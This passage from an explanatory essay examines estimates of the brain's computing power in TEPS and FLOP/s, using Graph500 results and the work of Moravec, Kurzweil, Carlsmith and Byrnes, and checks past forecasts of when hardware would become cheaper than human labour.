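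Brains are also much more densely connected than the benchmark's networks. AI Impacts counts 3,600 to 6,400 links per neuron, incoming and outgoing, against 32 per node in the benchmark. The group expected this to make little difference because the time a breadth-first search takes depends mainly on the total number of links. It pointed out that ten connected nodes with ten links each have about as many outside links as one node with ninety. It did allow for a small penalty, with the time per link rising in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of links. The fastest machines on Graph500 now search networks of 35 trillion to 140 trillion links, so on that assumption, moving to a brain's 180 trillion to 320 trillion would raise the time per link by at most 7%. Judging by recent scores, the real penalty for large networks seems far greater.

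### Checking the forecast

In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 H100 AI chips ranked first on Graph500 with 410 trillion TEPS. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, ran the test at a Dallas data centre belonging to the cloud-computing company CoreWeave. The test network had 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion links. The score is well inside AI Impacts' range for the brain and above the top of the narrower range based on energy use. At that speed, a computer could follow every link in a brain-sized network 1.3 to 2.3 times a second.

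However, the cluster would have trouble storing such a network. With 80 gigabytes on each chip, it has only two to four bytes for each synapse in a brain, and identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes nearly five bytes. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with far more memory, comes closer to a realistic test. In Graph500's June 2025 list, it reached 204 trillion TEPS on a network of about 140 trillion links, which is not far below the low estimate for the number of synapses in a brain.

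Newer machines have made little difference. The Dallas cluster is still first in the June 2026 rankings, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer that came first on the TOP500, is second, and Fugaku is third.

The cluster's cost can be estimated from H100 rental prices rather than a construction budget. Each chip contributes about 50 GTEPS, so at an assumed rent of $2 to $3 an hour, one GTEPS-hour costs four to six cents. The table compares that with the 2015 price and with what the price would be after ten years of AI Impacts' assumed trend.

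| | Sequoia, 2015 | Forecast for 2025 | H100 at $2 an hour | H100 at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per GTEPS-hour | $0.26 | $0.0008 | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| Brain, low estimate | $4,700 | $15 | $720 | $1,080 |
| Brain, high estimate | $170,000 | $530 | $26,000 | $38,000 |

The forecast implied a 300-fold improvement in ten years, but the actual improvement was between four- and sevenfold. At the energy-based firing rates, matching the brain's synapse traversals costs roughly $1,200 to $23,000 an hour. Even the lowest estimate, which was forecast to fall below $100 in 2022, is still at least seven times too high.

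The exact rental price hardly affects this conclusion. For the forecast to have been right, an H100 would have to rent for about four cents an hour. The chip can draw 700 watts, so its electricity alone would cost 3.5 cents an hour at the cheap rate AI Impacts used.

A fairer comparison would use the cost of owning the chips, since a rental price also covers the data centre, its staff and the owner's profit. If a buyer paid $40,000 for each H100, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and used it for five years, the improvement since Sequoia would be about thirteenfold. If the starting point is Mira's doubtful nine cents instead of Sequoia, the rented cluster only cuts the cost by about half.

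At the rental prices above, the cost of a traversal fell tenfold in about 12 to 16 years. That is close to the slow pace AI Impacts reported in 2017 for FLOP/s prices, a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years. If the cost kept falling at this rate, the lowest estimate for the brain would take another 11 to 16 years to fall to $100 an hour.

### Why the borrowed trend failed

AI Impacts' forecast depended on the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s staying roughly constant, but on the largest machines it has fallen sharply. Sequoia delivered about 1.5 GTEPS per trillion FLOP/s. Dividing Fugaku's 2025 Graph500 score by the TOP500 result in MEXT's table gives less than 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.02 for Frontier, an American supercomputer that performs three times as much arithmetic as Fugaku. Engineers have sped up arithmetic much more than communication between machines. This supports AI Impacts' argument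 that large computers run into a communication bottleneck, but it also means the group should not have used arithmetic to predict the price of communication.

Software improvements complicate any trend based on these scores. Fugaku scored 139 trillion TEPS on an earlier Graph500 list and later reached 204 trillion on the same 152,064 machines, an increase of almost half. The Dallas cluster improved even faster. It scored 127 trillion TEPS with 512 machines in June 2025 and 410 trillion with about twice as many in November, so the score per machine rose by about 60% in five months.

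NVIDIA attributes its record to a redesign of how the chips communicate. Usually, central processors move pieces of the network between machines, and the traffic becomes congested as the network grows. In NVIDIA's program, the chips instead send small messages directly to whichever chip already holds the relevant piece, bypassing the central processors, and the messages are grouped so that they travel efficiently. Price per TEPS therefore depends on how well the program is written as well as on the hardware, and a large part of the gain since 2015 may have come from better programs.

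### Traversals per watt

If a 20-watt brain makes 18 trillion to 640 trillion traversals a second, it makes 0.9 trillion to 32 trillion a second per watt. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks computers by the same measure, with separate lists for small and large networks. The table adds an upper limit for the Dallas cluster, calculated from the chips' rated power alone.

| System | Machines | Links in the network | TEPS per watt | Brain's advantage |
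|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-HNU, best on small networks | 1 | 1.1 billion | 22 billion | 40 to 1,400 times |
| Tianhe Exa-node prototype, best on large networks | 1 | 17 billion | 6.3 billion | 140 to 5,100 times |
| Dallas H100 cluster | about 1,000 | 35 trillion | at most 72 million | 13,000 to 450,000 times |
| TSUBAME4.0 | 128 | 34 billion | 14 million | 66,000 to 2.4 million times |

The power figures are rough. A server with Tianhe-HNU's 64 processor cores and three terabytes of memory would normally draw several hundred watts, but the list gives 83 watts, which may cover only part of the machine. For TSUBAME4.0, a Japanese supercomputer, the efficiency ranking uses 394 kilowatts, while Graph500's main list gives 885. Errors of this size cannot explain the more than thousandfold gap between the top and bottom rows. Even a Sony Xperia phone, which used 4.4 watts to search a network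 of about a million nodes, gets 17 times as many TEPS per watt as TSUBAME4.0.

Most of the difference comes from dividing the network among several machines. When a network fits in one machine, following a link means reading from that machine's memory, and the most heavily used parts of a small network may fit in the processor's own fast memory. If a program scatters a random network across 1,000 machines, 999 out of every 1,000 links lead to a different machine. Following such a link means sending a message through cables and switches, which takes longer and uses more energy. The processors also draw power while they wait.

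Comparing TSUBAME4.0 with the Tianhe prototype shows how large the penalty for using many machines can be. TSUBAME4.0 used 128 machines to traverse a network only twice the size of the one the prototype traversed on a single machine. It was only five times as fast and got less than a four-hundredth as many TEPS per watt. Differences in hardware and software explain some of the gap, but the 21 most efficient entries on the large-network list each ran on a single machine.

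Gan (2021), in *Customizing Graph500 for Tianhe Pre-exacale system*, says that searches spread over many machines are inefficient because the traffic between machines is irregular. Gan's improved program reached 2,132 GTEPS on 512 machines. Another of Gan's programs later scored 1,166 GTEPS on a small network, using one prototype machine from the same family of computers. Arithmetic loses much less efficiency when it is spread out. According to TOP500 (2026), computing efficiency tends to decrease only slightly as a system gets larger.

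### What a TEPS score leaves open

The gap between small and large networks is big enough to reverse the conclusion about the 2015 forecast. Ten machines like Tianhe-HNU would match the low estimate for the brain. Even at $100,000 each, together they would cost about $23 an hour over five years, below the $100 threshold. But each would search a separate network of about a billion links, while a brain has at least 180 trillion links in a single network. A forecaster who uses the cheapest TEPS available could conclude that cost parity has arrived, even though no one could run a brain-sized network at that price.

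Graph500 scores also count every link in the searched part of the network, including links that the computer never follows. A breadth-first search needs only one route to each node. Once the computer has found that route, it can skip the node's other links, and fast programs choose the direction of the search to skip as many as possible. Several entries on the main Graph500 list name this shortcut in their software.

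This matters for AI Impacts' claim that the number of links per node makes little difference, because a node with thousands of links has many more that can be skipped than a node with 32. A network wired as densely as a brain could therefore get a very high score with little extra work. A program that simulates spikes cannot skip links this way, because when a neuron fires, the signal goes to all of its synapses, including those on neurons that have already received other signals.

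The brain's wiring could also make the real task easier than the benchmark. Benchmark networks are random, which AI Impacts considered a particularly hard case. If neurons connect mostly to others nearby, a programmer could put neighbouring neurons on the same machine and avoid much of the traffic between machines that slows down a random search. A Graph500 score doesn't show how much this saving would offset the work of following every link. A better test would use a network with the brain's size and pattern of connections, and would count only the signals that the computer delivers.

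Even that test would give the price of simulating a brain's connections, which is a different task from running most current AI. NVIDIA contrasts the unpredictable structure of these networks with the regular, dense structure of image and language models. Such models mostly multiply large blocks of numbers, so an AI system that does useful work could cost far less per hour than matching the brain in TEPS.

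## How many arithmetic operations per second would match a brain?

Most forecasts of cost parity are based on arithmetic rather than communication, so they need a figure for the brain in FLOP/s. Published estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁵ and beyond. Much of that spread arises because some forecasters estimate the computing power needed to do the brain's job, while others estimate what it would take to copy the brain's parts.

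### Moravec's retina

Moravec looked for a piece of the brain whose job a computer could already do, and chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting edges or movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in comparable video, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

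10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a neuron. His estimate instead assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together.

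Moravec's estimate depends on his choice to scale by volume. He recalls an earlier version that scaled by the number of neurons and gave 10¹³. With the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the same method would give 10¹².

Moravec checked his figure against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because a hundredth or a third would have sounded just as plausible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since remarked that a program needs much less computing power than an insect's brain to play chess far better than a person.

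### Kurzweil's synapses

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil chose a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which Grace quotes him as believing "sufficient for functional emulation of human intelligence". Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collects related calculations. One starts from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹⁵. Another starts from software that imitates the brain regions used to locate sounds, and gives 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's figure leaves a tenfold margin above the larger result.

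Kurzweil also counted synapses. If 10¹¹ neurons have 1,000 connections each, and a connection resets in five milliseconds, 10¹⁴ connections can each act 200 times a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. This total assumes that every connection acts at its maximum rate, which the brain doesn't have the energy to sustain. It therefore doesn't confirm the other figure, though the two seem to agree. By Lennie's energy figures, neurons averaging even 13 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole body does. At the 0.16 to 1.2 spikes a second that the energy evidence supports for the cortex, Kurzweil's synapses would handle between 1.6 × 10¹³ and 1.2 × 10¹⁴ events a second, so his count is at least 160 times too high.

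Some estimates are still high because they assume that neurons fire at their maximum rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It assumes that each of 86 billion neurons performs 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and spikes 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest that a neuron's recovery time permits. Replacing that rate with the energy-based one lowers the estimate to between 1.4 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

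### Copying the biology

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a working copy in software. To estimate the operations needed per second, they multiplied the number of items the software must track by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. The estimate depends on how small the items are.

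| Level of detail | Items tracked | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each short stretch of neuron | 10¹⁶ variables | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each stretch | 10¹⁸ variables | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 |

For the chemical level, 10¹⁸ variables × 1,000 operations × 10,000 updates a second gives 10²⁵ operations a second. The entry for spiking neurons looks like an arithmetic error because, as Carlsmith points out, 10¹⁵ connections × 10 operations × 1,000 updates a second should come to 10¹⁹.

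These numbers are high partly because the software updates every item at every step, so a synapse that receives one spike a second still gets 1,000 updates in that second. They are also high because Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a method that would work without anyone understanding how the brain thinks. The software needs only a list of parts and the rules for how each part changes over time. Moravec could replace a patch of retina with a short program because he believed he knew what the patch was for, but an emulator has to reproduce the whole patch.

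Fitting a model to measurements of a real brain can also take a lot of computing, on top of what is needed to run the copy. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* leaves out the computing needed for fitting.

### Enough, equivalent and required

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. The fewest FLOP/s with which any possible machine could do the same tasks may be far lower.

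Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, illustrates the gap with an example added in December 2025. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly on a PC struggled to match its speed with a 3-gigahertz machine, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Yet less faithful imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Someone who knew only about the perfect imitation could conclude that 3 gigahertz was roughly enough to run the games, but would be badly wrong to think that much speed was required.

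*Equivalent* is harder to define. Moravec estimated that a person doing sums carries out less than one instruction per second, but that a computer would need 10¹⁴ instructions per second to imitate that person. Either figure could be called the brain's speed. Carlsmith finds several meanings in use: the FLOP/s needed to do the same tasks by any method, by a brain-like method, or by a method engineers could discover, and various analogies with how engineers rate computers. Whether engineers could discover the method matters most for cost parity, because an efficient program can't replace human work if nobody can find it.

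One working design can show that a computing budget is enough but not that it is required, as Carlsmith illustrates with a steel bridge. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. For those tasks, the sufficient and required budgets would be nearly equal, but Carlsmith did not investigate whether such tasks exist.

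### Adding up the signals

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's signals. It rests on the idea that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

He starts with the synapses:

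(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second

(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events) × (1 to 100 FLOPs per event) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low figure of one FLOP per event treats a synapse as a single stored number, its weight. When a spike arrives, the computer adds the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure allows for a spike's effect building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOPs for this, and the rest of the high figure leaves some room for other complications. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this arithmetic, compared with the 32 bits of a standard FLOP, because synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths.

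The neuron must then "decide" whether to fire. This looks cheap, since a brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. But the synapse budget counts only the moments when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, whereas a simulation may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
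|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion currents | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed cortical neuron | 10⁷ | 1 ms | 10²¹ |

Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his range. He considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than is needed and the Izhikevich model a decent default.

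The budget for learning is less certain, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. Some changes are too rare to matter, since only 3 to 5% of the small spines where synapses form in adult mice come and go in two weeks. Frequent changes to the strength of synapses require more computation. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse according to the activity on either side of it might take three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. Adding three budgets of the same size gives at most three times any one of them, so he keeps that range for the total.

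Middling values show where the operations go. Suppose a brain has 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses receiving 0.5 spikes a second, with one FLOP per event for transmission and ten for learning, and suppose that its neurons follow the Izhikevich model:

- Transmission takes 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
- Firing decisions take 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
- Learning takes 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The total is about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, not far from Carlsmith's own median of 10¹⁵ for a model of this kind. Transmission, which energy budgets help to measure, accounts for only a twentieth of it. Halving the firing rate would lower the total by little more than a quarter, because the firing decisions would still take the same number of operations. Christiano suggested that a program might reduce that number by collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then working out all its spikes at once.

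Nobody has tested such a model against a whole human brain, and even small nervous systems have been hard to simulate. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. A shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to have been the main obstacle, so the failure is better evidence of missing knowledge than of how many FLOP/s are needed.

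### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith also updated Moravec's approach, which he calls the functional method. Besides detecting edges and motion, as Moravec had assumed, the retina anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changing light. Deep neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images suggest that matching the retina alone would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

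A forecaster can scale an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, with multipliers ranging from 10³ to 10⁶. Moravec's retina estimate then implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain, while the estimates based on neural networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his main estimate is too low, because the networks may use many more operations than necessary and the retina is more specialised and less able to learn than most of the brain.

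Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOPs to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

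That surely underestimates what the brain does. The visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the networks of 2020 made mistakes that no person would make. If sorting pictures took only 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, the estimate would rise to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Nobody knows the real percentage, which is the main reason to give this method less weight. Carlsmith still takes it as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low. The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that computers with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

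Carlsmith also mentions a method based on communication, but did not vet its estimates. AI Impacts took its figure for the brain's synapse traversals and assumed that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as computers, about 1.7 GTEPS per trillion FLOP/s. That gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With the supercomputer Frontier's ratio of 0.02, the same method would give a figure about 85 times higher for the same brain, so its results seem to depend more on how engineers balance their machines than on the brain.

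Carlsmith combines the methods with an upper bound from the physics of computing. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He thinks the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required is below 10%.

His figure has become the usual starting point. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts 10¹⁵ in 2026 without a new derivation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶ and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It treats the "brain-equivalent" as a convenient unit and does not claim that that much computing would reproduce a mind. Agreement among such works should not count as independent confirmation.

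### What could push the number up

Dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when a neuron fires. Simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body, but dendrites can also combine signals and produce their own spikes. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and found that the networks needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Running one such network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in a brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulation, one layer of 128 units was enough.

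This is evidence for a higher figure, but it does not show that a neuron does that much useful computation. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller network might do as well. Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system itself could perform. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits.

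There is also an argument that dendrites add little to the operation count. A neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one ten-FLOP threshold operation takes 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results and applies its own, the total rises only to 1,120. Dendrites branch like a tree, so they can't have more of these junctions than inputs, which limits the extra operations. The argument is weaker if a computer has to update every branch each millisecond while each synapse receives a spike only once a second.

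Timing could raise the required number of operations. If each synapse must be updated every millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Some neural signals are precise to a millisecond or less, but elsewhere exact timing seems not to matter, because the brain keeps working despite random disturbances that shift its spikes.

Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. These chemicals can transform how a circuit behaves, but they act slowly and usually affect whole populations of cells. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a common type of chemical messenger. A computer could probably simulate such signals with little extra computation.

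A similar argument applies to glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's efforts are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour, so glia can do more than maintenance. But the brain has only about one glial cell per neuron, and a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if each glial cell needed as many FLOP/s as a neuron, the total would roughly double, which is small compared with the estimate's range of four orders of magnitude. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* holds instead that dendrites and the slower chemical and glial processes raise the estimate by orders of magnitude. That would follow if a machine had to simulate those processes in full, but it only has to reproduce their effect on the brain's output.

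### What could push it down

Neurons may duplicate one another's work. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles. Simulations of more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit showed that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. A machine that only had to produce the rhythm could do so without simulating neurons. Similarly, a computer can directly do the logarithms, multiplication and addition that researchers think one locust neuron does using the electrical properties of its branches when it detects an approaching object.

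Counting parts can also exaggerate how much a machine computes. Thousands of transistors switch when a chip multiplies two numbers, so counting each switch as an operation would give thousands of times the chip's rated FLOP/s. Forecasters who count synaptic events may be making the same mistake.

Some of the brain's work serves a body that an AI system does not have. Byrnes gives the sense of smell as an example but expects that leaving out such work would cut the computation needed by perhaps a factor of two. He also argues that the cerebellum is largely a workaround for the slowness of biological signals. If so, a computer could do without most of it. Since the cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, that would remove most of the firing decisions from Carlsmith's sum.

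Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more compelling than those for higher ones. He adds that it is generally easier to show that a given number of operations per second is enough than that it is required, so the comparison slightly favors the lower numbers.

### Could one graphics card be enough?

Forecasters who start from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s adjust it in opposite directions. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises it 10 to 100 times for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and arrives at 10²⁴ FLOPs a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a hundredfold uncertainty either way. Byrnes lowers it, giving a 75% probability that a gaming PC of January 2023 with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable in science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gives an 85% probability that a top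 gaming PC of 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or better.

He argues that 10¹⁴ is a better count of synapses than 10¹⁵, and that one FLOP per synaptic event is plenty. With at most one spike a second, this gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is more than the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³. He then claims that the requirement could be perhaps 100 times lower, because a program that uses the brain's methods directly should need far less computing than one that simulates neurons using those methods. His conclusion depends on some of this reduction, but he doesn't derive it. His count also leaves out firing decisions, which in the Izhikevich model would take about 16 times as much computing as the card can provide.

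The disagreement with *GATE* is partly about timing. Byrnes estimates how much computing an AI would need three years after people widely know how to build one, when programmers have had time to make it more efficient. The first such AI would probably need more. Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with extra computing.

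### Memory and bandwidth

A computer also has to store the information it works on and move it to the processor fast enough. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that there is enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processor busy, and warns that his FLOP/s estimates alone don't show whether a particular computer would match a person. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model in Carlsmith's table, simulated a brain without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every step.

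Estimates of the brain's memory also differ widely. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 1,000 terabytes. Byrnes originally put the information an adult has learned at no more than 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also conceded that a system may need much more capacity while it is learning than it needs to store what it has learned.

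The revision weakens the case for a single card. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge and read all of it 100 times a second, but it cannot hold 100 gigabytes. Byrnes has kept his probabilities. He argues that most memories are dormant at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a reminder before they see a connection. Even if he is wrong about that, five cards would hold all 100 gigabytes and cost a tiny fraction of the $2.6 million budget for human-level hardware.

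The result is very different if the machine has to store every synapse. The table's assumptions are 10¹⁴ synapses stored at one byte each, one spike a second, and Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Resource | Needed | One RTX 4090 | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 12 |
| Reading memory | 10¹⁴ bytes per second | 10¹² bytes per second | 100 |
| Storing the synapses | 10¹⁴ bytes | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 4,200 |

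A single machine worker needs 4,200 cards, but a forecaster who looked only at FLOP/s would budget for 12. The cost per worker falls if many identical copies run together, because they can share one set of stored synapses. On these figures, 4,200 cards could read memory fast enough for about 42 copies, or 100 cards per copy. That is still about eight times the budget based on arithmetic, and it assumes that the copies do not learn different things and that moving signals between cards adds no overhead.

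## When did forecasters expect the machine to become cheaper, and were they right?

Forecasts based on FLOP/s have put the date of human-level hardware anywhere from 1986 to 2116, depending on their estimate of the brain's computing power, the maximum price they allowed for the hardware, and the trend they assumed in computer prices. Many of those dates have passed by late 2026, so we can check these forecasts against current chip prices.

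### Moravec's changing dates

In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could match his estimate of the brain's computing power by connecting a million single-chip computers, in about ten years and for a few billion dollars. Nobody funded it, and by the end of the 1970s he hoped instead for spending like that of the weapons laboratories, which he thought would produce a large enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he considered even that unlikely and began to ask when an ordinary computer would be powerful enough. He predicted that a $10,000 machine would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030.

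In the 1990s Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ and lowered the price he assumed for the machine to $1,000. Together these changes required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but his forecast date hardly changed. He still expected suitable computers in the 2020s because recent data showed computing prices falling faster than before.

By 2009 he had changed his mind about the trend, writing in a passage quoted by Grace that "cost and size reductions have abated" since 1990. He now expected home computers to need another 20 or 30 years to reach his figure for the brain. They then ran at about a ten-thousandth of that figure, so he was assuming a tenfold gain every 5 to 7.5 years. *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008) predicted that by 2050 computers with 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence.

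### Grace's five dates

In 2015 Grace combined several estimates of the computing a brain needs with a single set of prices. A billion FLOP/s (one GFLOP/s) cost about $3 to buy, or about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour for each FLOP/s when spread over three years. A brain that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would therefore cost $100,000 an hour to run, a thousand times the $100 that Grace took as the price of a person. If computing became ten times cheaper every four years, the cost would fall to $100 an hour after 12 years, in 2027.

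The table shows Grace's results. The last column gives Sandberg and Bostrom's own 2008 estimates of the year when $1 million would buy enough hardware. Their earlier dates come from extending the price trend for supercomputers, and the later ones come from extending the trend for ordinary computers.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Parity at $100 an hour | Sandberg and Bostrom's dates |
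|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted from MIPS | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 | |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | |
| Copy of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Copy with electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Copy with chemical detail | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2044 or 2087 |

Grace obtained the 2009 date by extending the price trend backwards from 2015. Hardware matching Moravec's estimate cost about a thirtieth of a $100 wage that year, and prices take six years to fall by a factor of about thirty at the assumed rate. If Moravec's estimate of the brain was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

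Most of the 46-year spread comes from the brain estimates, which differ by a factor of 300 billion. But the choice of price trend can matter nearly as much. In Sandberg and Bostrom's forecasts, switching between supercomputer prices and ordinary computer prices moves the date for a chemically detailed copy of a brain by 43 years.

### The price to beat

Moravec and Grace read the same price data and got dates more than a decade apart, because he was waiting for a $1,000 machine. Other forecasters set the price much closer to Grace's. One of them posted a calculation online in 2002, which someone then forwarded to a mailing list for people who build computing clusters from ordinary PCs. Brown (2002), in *Hardware Progress*, quoted the post and replied to it. The poster estimated an "economic crossover", the hardware budget at which computer intelligence becomes cheaper than human intelligence:

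5 times a person's working hours × 5 years × $120,000 a year = $3 million

The $120,000 was the full annual cost of a technical professional, who might work 1,750 of the 8,766 hours in a year. Working five times those hours, the machine would run day and night, and it would do so for five years at about $68 an hour.

The last column of the next table compares the budgets by applying each one to the same brain of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, using Grace's 2015 price and assuming a tenfold gain every four years.

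| Forecaster | Hardware budget | Working time | Cost per working hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $1,000 | 40 hours a week for 3 years | $0.16 | 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | $1 million | Nonstop for 3 years | $38 | 2013 |
| AI Impacts | $2.6 million | Nonstop for 3 years | $100 | 2011 |
| Post quoted by Brown | $3 million | Nonstop for 5 years | $68 | 2011 |

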